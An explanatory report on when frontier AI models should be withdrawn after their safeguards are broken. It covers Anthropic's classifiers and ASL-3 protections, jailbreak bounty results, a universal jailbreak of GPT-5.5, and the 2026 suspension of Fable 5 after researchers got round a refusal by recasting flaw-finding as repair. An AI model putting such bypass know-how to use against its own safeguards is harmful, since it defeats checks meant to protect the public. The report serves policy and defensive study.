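# Withdrawing an AI Model After Its Safeguards Are Broken

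## What does it mean for safeguards to justify a release?

Withdrawing an AI model means ending all users' access to it after release. The question of whether to withdraw a model comes up mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build these models and mostly run them on servers that they or their partners control. Some of the models can, or might, give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Developers release them anyway when they judge that safeguards will prevent such people from getting that help. People then try to get past the safeguards, and some succeed.

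### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects misuse of a model. Developers usually combine several, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, restricting who can use it, and searching past conversations for signs of abuse. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the central safeguard since 2025 has been the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever it flags as dangerous.

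Anthropic builds its classifiers from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden uses. Staff generate artificial requests and answers from those rules and train the classifiers on them. In one example Anthropic gives, a classifier should allow help with college chemistry homework but block help with making chemicals on the most restricted international list. According to Anthropic, when a biology request is blocked on Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, a less capable model answers it instead.

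Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and a developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. A wider margin annoys more users who have harmless requests.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them, so that the user can work with the model more or less as if it had no safeguards. There is a continuum between the two. The quality of the answers also matters, because many jailbreaks make them worse, and vague or wrong answers are of little use to a weapon-maker even if they cover every question in a field. Anthropic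 therefore worries most about what it calls "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which work across a whole field and leave the quality of the answers largely intact. The mildest jailbreaks may reach only into the safety margin and unlock things that were probably harmless anyway.

### From safeguards to permission

The reasoning that links safeguards to release goes by the name of the if-then commitment: if a model can do X, its developer will release it only with safeguards Y. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the fullest introduction. (Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

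Karnofsky's worked example concerns an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "tripwire", the capability that triggers the commitment, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests this could mean giving someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise a better than 10 percent chance of success. Once a model crosses the tripwire, the developer may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

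The scheme appeals partly because people can agree to it while disagreeing about how close the danger is. Those who expect the capability soon get protections soon, and anyone who thinks it will never arrive can assume the commitment will require little of them beyond some testing. Sixteen companies accepted a general version at a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to the UK government, they promised in the most extreme case to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

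Applied to a release, the argument has three steps:

1. The model has, or may have, a dangerous capability.
2. The safeguards reduce the risk from that capability to an acceptable level.
3. So the developer may release the model.

When a developer writes this argument out in full, with evidence for each step, the result is a safety case.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on these grounds in May 2025. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied the stricter levels to capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not have the matching protections ready in time. Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic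 released under the third level, ASL-3.

The concern behind ASL-3 was that a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model crosses the threshold when it can do this. The experts Anthropic consulted said that such projects take a long time, require skill and often fail, and they thought a model would contribute mostly by helping repeatedly over a long period. The protections therefore aim to stop extended assistance. Anthropic said at the launch that they do not aim to stop narrow jailbreaks or to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. At first, the new classifiers covered only biological weapons.

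Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out seven requirements for deployment. The company had to:

- map the ways in which someone could misuse the model catastrophically;
- build several layers of defence;
- have testers attack those layers (known as red-teaming) and show that realistic attackers would be highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently;
- find and fix any break promptly enough that it would not meaningfully add to an attacker's abilities;
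- monitor the system against evidence specified in advance;
- vet any user who gets a version with fewer safeguards;
- hold partners that host the model to the same criteria.

A separate set of security rules covered theft of the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model itself.

Anthropic did all this without having established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had fallen well short of it but improved on some tests related to biological weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better still, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from anything they had tried before. The company could no longer rule the capability out, and confirming it would take longer than the launch allowed. It also wanted practice with the new protections before it strictly needed them, and it kept the option of removing them if further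 tests were reassuring.

The tests did not settle whether Opus 4 had the dangerous capability, so the first step of the argument never got beyond "may have". Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) introduced a rewritten policy and described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company cannot argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them is weak evidence that the risk is high. Even an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are already out by the time such studies finish. A jailbreak of such a model still matters, even though the capability behind the safeguards may not exist, because Anthropic chose to act as though it did, and its reasons for that precaution still apply after someone gets past the safeguards.

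### What a break takes away

A jailbreak after launch undermines the second step. The third step may also fail, depending on what the developer originally claimed about its safeguards.

A developer might justify a release by claiming that the people its safeguards exist to stop cannot break them. One good jailbreak would refute that claim, and the release would no longer be justified until the developer could make a better case. Karnofsky's worked example leans towards this standard. In it, a determined attacker must "reliably fail", and he suggests checking this with a red team that certifies the safeguards only if it cannot get dangerous behaviour out of the model. By that standard, a jailbreak that an outsider finds in the week after launch should count as much as one the red team found the week before.

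A developer can also make the weaker claim that breaks in its safeguards will be rare and hard to find, and that it will notice and repair them before anyone can do much with them. Under this claim, a single jailbreak is expected, so it triggers a repair but doesn't revoke the permission to release the model.

Anthropic openly took the weaker line when it released the model. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets the standard, which requires robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model, as calling for "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm rather than safeguards that are "100% effective". Its better argument is that the standard also requires monitoring and rapid repair, which would be pointless if the safeguards never failed. Its appeal to the policy's general commitment to proportion is less persuasive, since proportion could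 excuse almost any level of protection. Anthropic was also interpreting its own rule in the document that explains why it had met that rule. Still, the interpretation matches how the company acted before launch. Testers had already found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic went ahead because it had fixes for them.

The weaker claim has the merit that Anthropic put numbers on parts of it:

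| What the company claimed | What it offered in support (May 2025) |
|---|---|
| Breaks are rare | It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on 1 day in 5 to 10, or less |
| Breaks are costly | It estimated about 50 hours of skilled work to find a good one, and offered up to $26,000 for a report |
| Someone will notice | Rewards for reporting, monitoring of past traffic, and contractors watching forums and black markets |
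| Repair is fast | Often 1 to 10 days for a classifier update, and weeks to months for a fundamental flaw |

At the upper limit, one day in five to ten is about 36 to 73 days a year. That is a lot of days for a weapons safeguard to be open to anyone with a search engine, but Anthropic considered it acceptable because it assumed that building a weapon takes dozens of questions spread over weeks or months. A hole that closes within days would then interrupt the project without giving much away. Anthropic concedes that this assumption could be wrong. Someone might extract a good plan in a short session and carry it out later without the model, and the company says it is harder to be sure of its protection in that case. The assumption is weaker still for hacking, where a single output may be enough and the attacker keeps it even if the classifier is fixed the next day. In a draft scale for rating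 jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic accepts that one output, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software, could be serious enough to require a response by itself, even if the technique behind it is narrow.

The evidence on repair is encouraging but limited. In one experiment, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks by date, generated variations on the older half, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. It also raised more false alarms, which went from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of biology questions. But the people behind the newer attacks had never faced the retrained classifier, so they had no chance to adapt to it. The gain is smaller against attacks that differ from the known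 ones, and Anthropic expects that some future methods will get around this kind of defence altogether.

So even the weaker claim fails if universal jailbreaks turn up much more often than forecast, if attackers keep finding them before the company does, or if the company can't fix a flaw. Anthropic promised to investigate developments that could materially weaken its argument and to take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days". The possible measures it listed include stronger classifiers and bigger rewards for reporting, but not ending access to the model.

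Public statements about a release often mix the two claims. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public but gave the same underlying model, named Mythos 5 and with its hacking safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Only the safeguards justified the wider release. In its launch post, Anthropic said it had earlier made such a release conditional on safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", which sounds like the strict claim. Later in the post, it said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. Three days after the launch, the company suspended both models because of a government order over a reported jailbreak. It defended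 itself entirely on the weaker claim in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

### Four responses, and two other kinds of surprise

A deployment correction is any change that a developer makes to a released model, or access to it, in response to a danger. A patch changes the safeguards so that a particular break stops working, usually by retraining a classifier. A restriction narrows who can use the model or what they can use it for. A rollback replaces the model with an earlier or less capable version. A withdrawal, which company policies sometimes call "de-deploying" the model, ends access for everyone.

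Developers may need the same tools when they discover after launch that a model can do more than they thought. Karnofsky warns that a model which seems to lack a capability in testing may show it once people prompt it differently, train it further or connect it to other software. In that case the first step of the argument was wrong, and the safeguards may be working as designed but against a different danger. If Opus 4 had turned out to be capable of dangerous hacking, people could have misused it that way without a jailbreak, because classifiers for biological weapons would not have blocked hacking requests.

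Theft of the weights is worse, because a thief can run the model on other machines, out of reach of the developer's classifiers and monitoring, and can train away its refusals. Anthropic treated theft as a separate danger with its own defences, including limiting how fast data can leave its systems and requiring two people to approve access to the weights. Those defences had to prevent the theft, because a stolen copy would keep running even if the company patched its own copy or withdrew the model from every customer.

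## How often are these safeguards broken?

Skilled attackers nearly always find some way past the safeguards on a frontier model, usually within hours or days. Universal jailbreaks are rarer, and some of the newest systems have so far withstood attempts to find one. Most public evidence comes from testers invited by companies or governments to attack a model and report back. Criminals who find a jailbreak have little reason to publish it, so there are probably more breaks than have been reported.

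### The public challenge of February 2025

In the first large test of Anthropic's classifiers, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a prize of up to $15,000, according to the company's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Nobody got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single technique, as the rules required. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic reworked the method and then, from February 3 to 10, 2025, let anyone attack a system trained to block questions about chemical weapons.

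The challenge had eight levels with one question each. An automated grader passed an answer if it shared enough detail with the answer of a model that had no safeguards. About 13,960 people tried it, but Anthropic based its results on the 339 who passed at least one level, because it wanted to know how the system performed against people with some experience. Those 339 spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 chats.

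Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the technique for some of the other questions. The remaining two got all eight answers in ways that did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic had offered $10,000 to the first person to clear every level and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

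Anthropic later estimated that each of the four winners needed at least 33 hours, and about 50 on average, which matches the figure it used to set its rewards for Claude Opus 4. Even attackers who had already got the model to answer seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth. The answers were worse than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions, but this may be weak evidence of how well the jailbreaks worked, because participants moved on as soon as the grader passed their answers.

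The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out in the laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so no jailbreak was patched while a participant was still developing it.

The challenge tested a research prototype, so there was no release to revoke. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already on sale without these classifiers, and the case for selling it did not depend on them. Three months later, Anthropic relied on classifiers to justify releasing Opus 4, but these were different ones, which were smaller, blocked fewer harmless requests and covered biological weapons instead of chemical ones. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not guarantee they would be as robust. Its evidence that they had improved covered only known techniques.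 The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of a stored set of previously successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for the prototype that had survived the two-month test.

### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic next paid red-teamers to attack four successive systems, each with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

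| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first screen, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme |
| Production version, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | None |

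The production version, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, was cheap to run and faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. It refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so the company did not get this result by blocking requests indiscriminately.

This looks like steady progress, and it probably is, but the numbers at the bottom of the table are small. Suppose the production version had been no better than the previous generation. At the old rate, testers would have expected about 1.1 universal jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and by chance alone they would have found none about one time in three. For high-risk vulnerabilities the old rate predicts 3.7, and a count of one or zero would come up about one time in nine. (Both sums treat every attempt as equally likely to succeed, which is crude, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards partway through the series.)

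A better reason for caution is that, according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, though nobody in the programme did. The experts put in substantial effort and used automated tools. A bounty that finds nothing therefore shows only that its participants failed in the time they had. The production version's clean result has the same limitation.

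The two-month test of the original prototype of Anthropic's method ended without a universal jailbreak, as did testing in January 2026. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the January result as the first of its kind. The difference in 2026 was that Anthropic could get this result from a system that was practical to deploy.

The jailbreaks that worked often made the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues ran two of them on Claude Opus 4 while it took a graduate-level science test, and its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two scores worried them because it suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

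### GPT-5.5

The clearest safeguard failure on record involves GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was treating as highly capable at hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before and after release, tested it in April 2026. In AISI's own trials, the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The same attack would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The safeguards were meant to keep the general public from getting this kind of help.

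OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in agentic settings, where the model uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself.

OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards and released the model. The institute tried to check the final version but could not, because the copy it received had a configuration problem, so no outsider had confirmed the fix when GPT-5.5 launched. OpenAI also reported that its final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other external red-teaming campaigns, for both hacking and biology. This is reassuring, but those jailbreaks did not include the institute's. An internal advisory group at OpenAI concluded that the safeguards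 sufficiently minimised the risk.

For its successor, GPT-5.6, OpenAI put much more effort into looking for universal jailbreaks itself. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. It planned to continue the automated attacks throughout deployment and to reproduce, fix and retest any reported jailbreaks, so it clearly expected to find more holes after launch.

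### Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and wrote in its *System Card* (2026) that it expected the model's hacking classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Most of the testers worked on realistic offensive tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or writing ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that its older, weaker models could usually complete, so that a failure to complete one would suggest that the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the ability.

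The tests that Anthropic organised went well for the defence:

- In a public bounty, attackers made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and completed two individual tasks, both among the simpler ones. They were attacking Claude Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards, not Fable 5 itself.
- A private bounty on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.
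- An automated attacker built by Anthropic completed 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their ordinary safeguards.
- Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, got Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Adapting the approach to the launch version took five days. The firm spent about five more days on a powerful automated method that the UK institute had published in February, and found no universal jailbreak that way either.

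Bounty participants faced restrictions that a real attacker would not. They could not connect their own software directly to the model or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifier blocked them. Anthropic listed both among its reasons for limited confidence in the results.

The UK institute tested the final launch version and got further. Within a few hours, its red-teamers developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row as an agent. They could not yet get it to complete long tasks reliably, and they were still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model.

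After the US government forced the model offline three days later, Anthropic said testers had not found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, IT Brief UK reported. The company repeated this on June 30. Its statement and the institute's findings can both be true, because "universal" can refer to breadth or depth. The institute's jailbreak was fairly broad, covering more than one area of hacking, but shallow, giving reliable results only for single questions. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously", and many of those tasks require a long series of actions. By that definition, the institute had not found one by launch day. It did not claim to have found one, and its statement does not use the word "universal".

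A broader claim by Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the institute's results. On June 30 Anthropic wrote that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were "minor" and reached no further than the safety margin or ambiguous territory. The "malicious agentic tool-calls" that the institute described seem to go beyond the safety margin. Anthropic may have meant that the jailbreaks gave users nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, as it had said of the known cases on June 12. But the institute was describing which requests got through, not what an attacker gained from them.

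The institute warned against comparing six hours for GPT-5.5 with more than two days for Fable 5 and concluding that Anthropic's safeguards were several times stronger. It had little time and was adapting its methods to long agentic tasks, and it said that the effort involved did not measure relative robustness. The US government's counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested Fable 5's safeguards, both at launch strength and after a revision in late June. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but this assessment came without any counts.

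Other reports of breaks followed the launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered a hacker who claimed success almost immediately, though Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon found the narrower bypass that led to the suspension. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran hundreds of thousands of automated attempts against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and had a panel of three AI models check each apparent success. He concluded that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Fable 5's special classifiers guard far fewer categories than he tested, so his conclusion applies to the model as a whole and does not show how often the hacking classifiers failed.

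By September 2026 there was a Fable 5.1, for which Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This wording differs from the claim about Fable 5. "Critical" is presumably a grade on Anthropic's draft severity scale, so the new statement could be true even if someone had found a universal jailbreak with a lower grade.

### How close to certain is a break?

Eight systems have published results: Anthropic's original prototype, the challenge system, the four second-generation systems, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Testers got some forbidden material out of all eight and found a universal jailbreak in five. These results are only a rough guide, because seven of the eight systems are Anthropic's and the definitions changed from test to test. They suggest that once experts have had days or weeks to look, some break is close to certain and a universal one is about as likely as not.

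A model on public sale also faces many more attackers than took part in any of these tests. The February 2025 challenge drew over 800,000 chats in a week. At the success rate of attempts on the January 2026 production system, that many chats would yield about four high-risk vulnerabilities. Four is probably too high for one week, since most casual users are less skilled than paid red-teamers, but a model stays on sale for months.

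CNAS gives a theoretical reason to expect this to continue. A classifier learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples and can only approximate it, so it will always misclassify some requests. Better training data makes these errors harder to find. The argument doesn't predict how long it will take to find one, which matters more for safety than whether errors exist. It is consistent with both Trajectory Labs' five days of failed attempts and the successful six-hour effort on GPT-5.5.

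Anthropic forecast that attackers would have a public universal jailbreak for Opus 4 on at most one day in five to ten, and that classifier fixes would take one to ten days. That forecast allowed for anywhere from about four to 73 new public jailbreaks a year. If a fix takes *r* days and a new public jailbreak appears every *T* days on average, attackers have a working one about *r*/*T* of the time. If fixes take ten days and attackers have a working jailbreak one day in ten, a new one appears every 100 days, or about four times a year. If fixes take one day and attackers have one on one day in five, a new one appears every five days, or 73 times a year.

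A regulator deciding whether a model should be withdrawn learns very little from the mere existence of a jailbreak. Suppose, for illustration, that testers eventually find a jailbreak in 99% of models with poor safeguards and 95% of models with good ones. Finding one would then raise the odds that a model's safeguards are poor by a factor of 99/95, or about 4%. A universal jailbreak found within six hours is much stronger evidence of poor safeguards, because good ones should rarely fail that way. How long the attack took, how much it unlocked and how long it kept working are all more informative than its success alone.

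A rule that ended a release at the first jailbreak of any kind would have stopped GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 before they launched, since the UK institute had already broken the safeguards on both to some degree. In practice, it would ban the public release of such models until someone invents a defence that nobody can break. Some people would welcome that, and Karnofsky's strict standard, under which a determined attacker must reliably fail, comes close to requiring it. But people who want a ban should argue for it directly rather than present it as a rule for responding to failures.

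A rule that applied only to universal jailbreaks would leave more models on the market, but someone other than the developer would have to write the definition. The Fable 5 dispute was over whether single answers count or only completed tasks, and testers disagreed about whether the third system in Anthropic's 2026 series passed. The rule would have to specify the questions, the skill of the attackers and the hours they get. It would also have to specify who confirms a repair, because after GPT-5.5's safeguards were completely broken, OpenAI released the model with a fix that the institute had been unable to test.

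## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was suspended over a jailbreak?

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 three days after it went on sale, and customers waited almost 19 days to get it back. The US government forced the shutdown after researchers at Amazon got past part of the model's hacking safeguards. According to CNAS, it was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic and the government agree on most of the dates but disagree about how bad the break was and how Anthropic responded when officials raised it.

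### The launch

Anthropic had already told the public that models of this class were dangerous. In April 2026 it released the first, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a group of cyberdefenders and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On June 9 it released the successor in two forms. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards, went to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

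Fable 5's classifiers passed most requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic with both models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to investigate jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests.

Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already bad. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the president had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged that in court.

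A June 2 executive order had set out a voluntary scheme in which developers would show frontier models to the government up to 30 days before release, but the scheme was not yet running when Fable 5 came out. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the launch date several times and that nobody objected.

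### June 12

Axios reconstructed the events of the next day and a half from unnamed sources on both sides. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's public status notice, gives a more exact time for the shutdown.

| US Eastern time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday night, June 11 | Amazon calls officials about a jailbreak; at least five other companies call that evening or the next morning | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
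| Early Friday | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, without success | An official, in Axios |
| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | A source at Anthropic, in Axios |
| 5:21 pm | An export control letter reaches the company | Anthropic |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts notice of the suspension | IsDown |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |

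The letter came from the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the Mythos or Fable models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that this covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

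The letter's purpose seems to have been a full withdrawal, though it did not mention one. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Amodei reportedly said, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the call, but it fits the earlier demand to take both models down.

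Including Mythos 5 in the suspension is harder to explain. The jailbreak bypassed Fable 5's hacking safeguards, which Mythos 5 never had. Mythos 5 relied on vetting instead, and nobody had reported that the vetting had failed in this case. thezvi argues that there was no reason to cut off Glasswing partners even if the jailbreak was serious.

### What the researchers got from the model

Anthropic says that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued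 flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems. The researchers still got it to fix the flaws, and they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes.

Moussouris does not mention an exploit. She and Anthropic may be describing the same code, because a script that tests a fix often attempts the attack the fix is meant to stop.

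She did not consider any of this a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she called help with that work the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security. She also predicted that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. She is right about its value, but Fable 5 had refused the direct request and then produced much the same information, so this was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense of the word. Anthropic later conceded this, calling the case "borderline" and saying that the technique had reached a behaviour the classifiers blocked only out of caution.

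A repair can also help an attacker, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and anyone who sees the fix can work out where the flaw was. The main question is whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere.

In Anthropic's comparison tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tried eight models on the single exploit demonstration, and all eight reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. Kimi K2.7 matters most here because anyone can download it, and no export control letter to an American company can make it unavailable.

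The company stood to benefit from this result, but others in the field expected the same. Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their agreement is stronger evidence about AI models in general than about Amazon's findings, since Moussouris, who also signed, believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

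If the tests are right, the jailbreak provided no uplift in the cases Amazon tried. An administration official gave Axios a reason the jailbreak might still matter. The official said the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none had reached the level of Mythos. On this view, the weak results of one demonstration don't matter, because the safeguards were all that separated the public from a far more capable model, and someone had found a gap in them. thezvi compares this argument to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, hurting nobody but remaining loose.

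thezvi rejects the argument in this case and suggests an experiment that could test it. Take real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos can exploit and the weaker models cannot. Have people attack it through Fable 5 using Amazon's technique, without telling them where the flaw is, and have others try with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If the first group does better, the gap in the safeguards is dangerous. Anthropic's comparison had a different design. It showed that weaker models could match what Amazon had already obtained, which leaves open how much more a determined attacker could have obtained by the same route. The company said the reported technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but that too describes the results so far.

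### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and was previously the administration's AI czar, gave the government's side on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei declined when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. His account was second-hand, and he presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

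His argument is stronger than many of its critics allowed. Anthropic had kept the first Mythos model from the public because of what it could do, and justified releasing Fable 5 by pointing to its safeguards. It had also admitted that jailbreaks would happen and promised to catch and stop them quickly. Within three days a major cloud provider reported one. Officials could not know in a few hours whether it was a curiosity or the first sign of something worse. A short pause would have done little harm compared with leaving a dangerous model available. By this account, they asked for a pause, and the company told them the problem was minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come "had Anthropic taken it seriously" and fixed the problem or paused access.

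Anthropic answered that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The letter contained no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public, and it said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It wrote that recalling a model over every narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

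The complaint about verbal evidence is accurate, but it omits that Anthropic, according to its own statement, had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon had reportedly shared its findings with Anthropic first. So the company knew about the technique, even if officials never confirmed in writing that it was the one they meant.

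The warning about the whole industry would be correct if the rule were to recall any model with any jailbreak, since testers can break nearly every system in some way. But the government may have been applying a narrower rule. Sacks and the officials who spoke to Axios describe a model at the level of Mythos, a reported jailbreak, and a developer that would neither patch nor pause. Few releases would meet all three conditions. Nobody had written such a rule down before June 12, though, so Anthropic could not have known it was breaking one.

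The accounts of the refusal are more compatible than the public quarrel suggests. The official in Axios describes hours of persuasion early on Friday, and the source at Anthropic describes an ultimatum at 1 pm, but both could have happened. In its statement, Anthropic does not deny that it turned down a request, and its argument that the jailbreak was too minor for a recall reads like its reason for refusing.

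Anthropic may not have had a real choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it. Judging by the pace of its 2025 experiment on rapid repair, the company could not have gotten a patch to users within 90 minutes, so only a withdrawal could meet the ultimatum. Sacks's version can be true only if officials offered the choice earlier and with more time, and whether they did has not been publicly reported.

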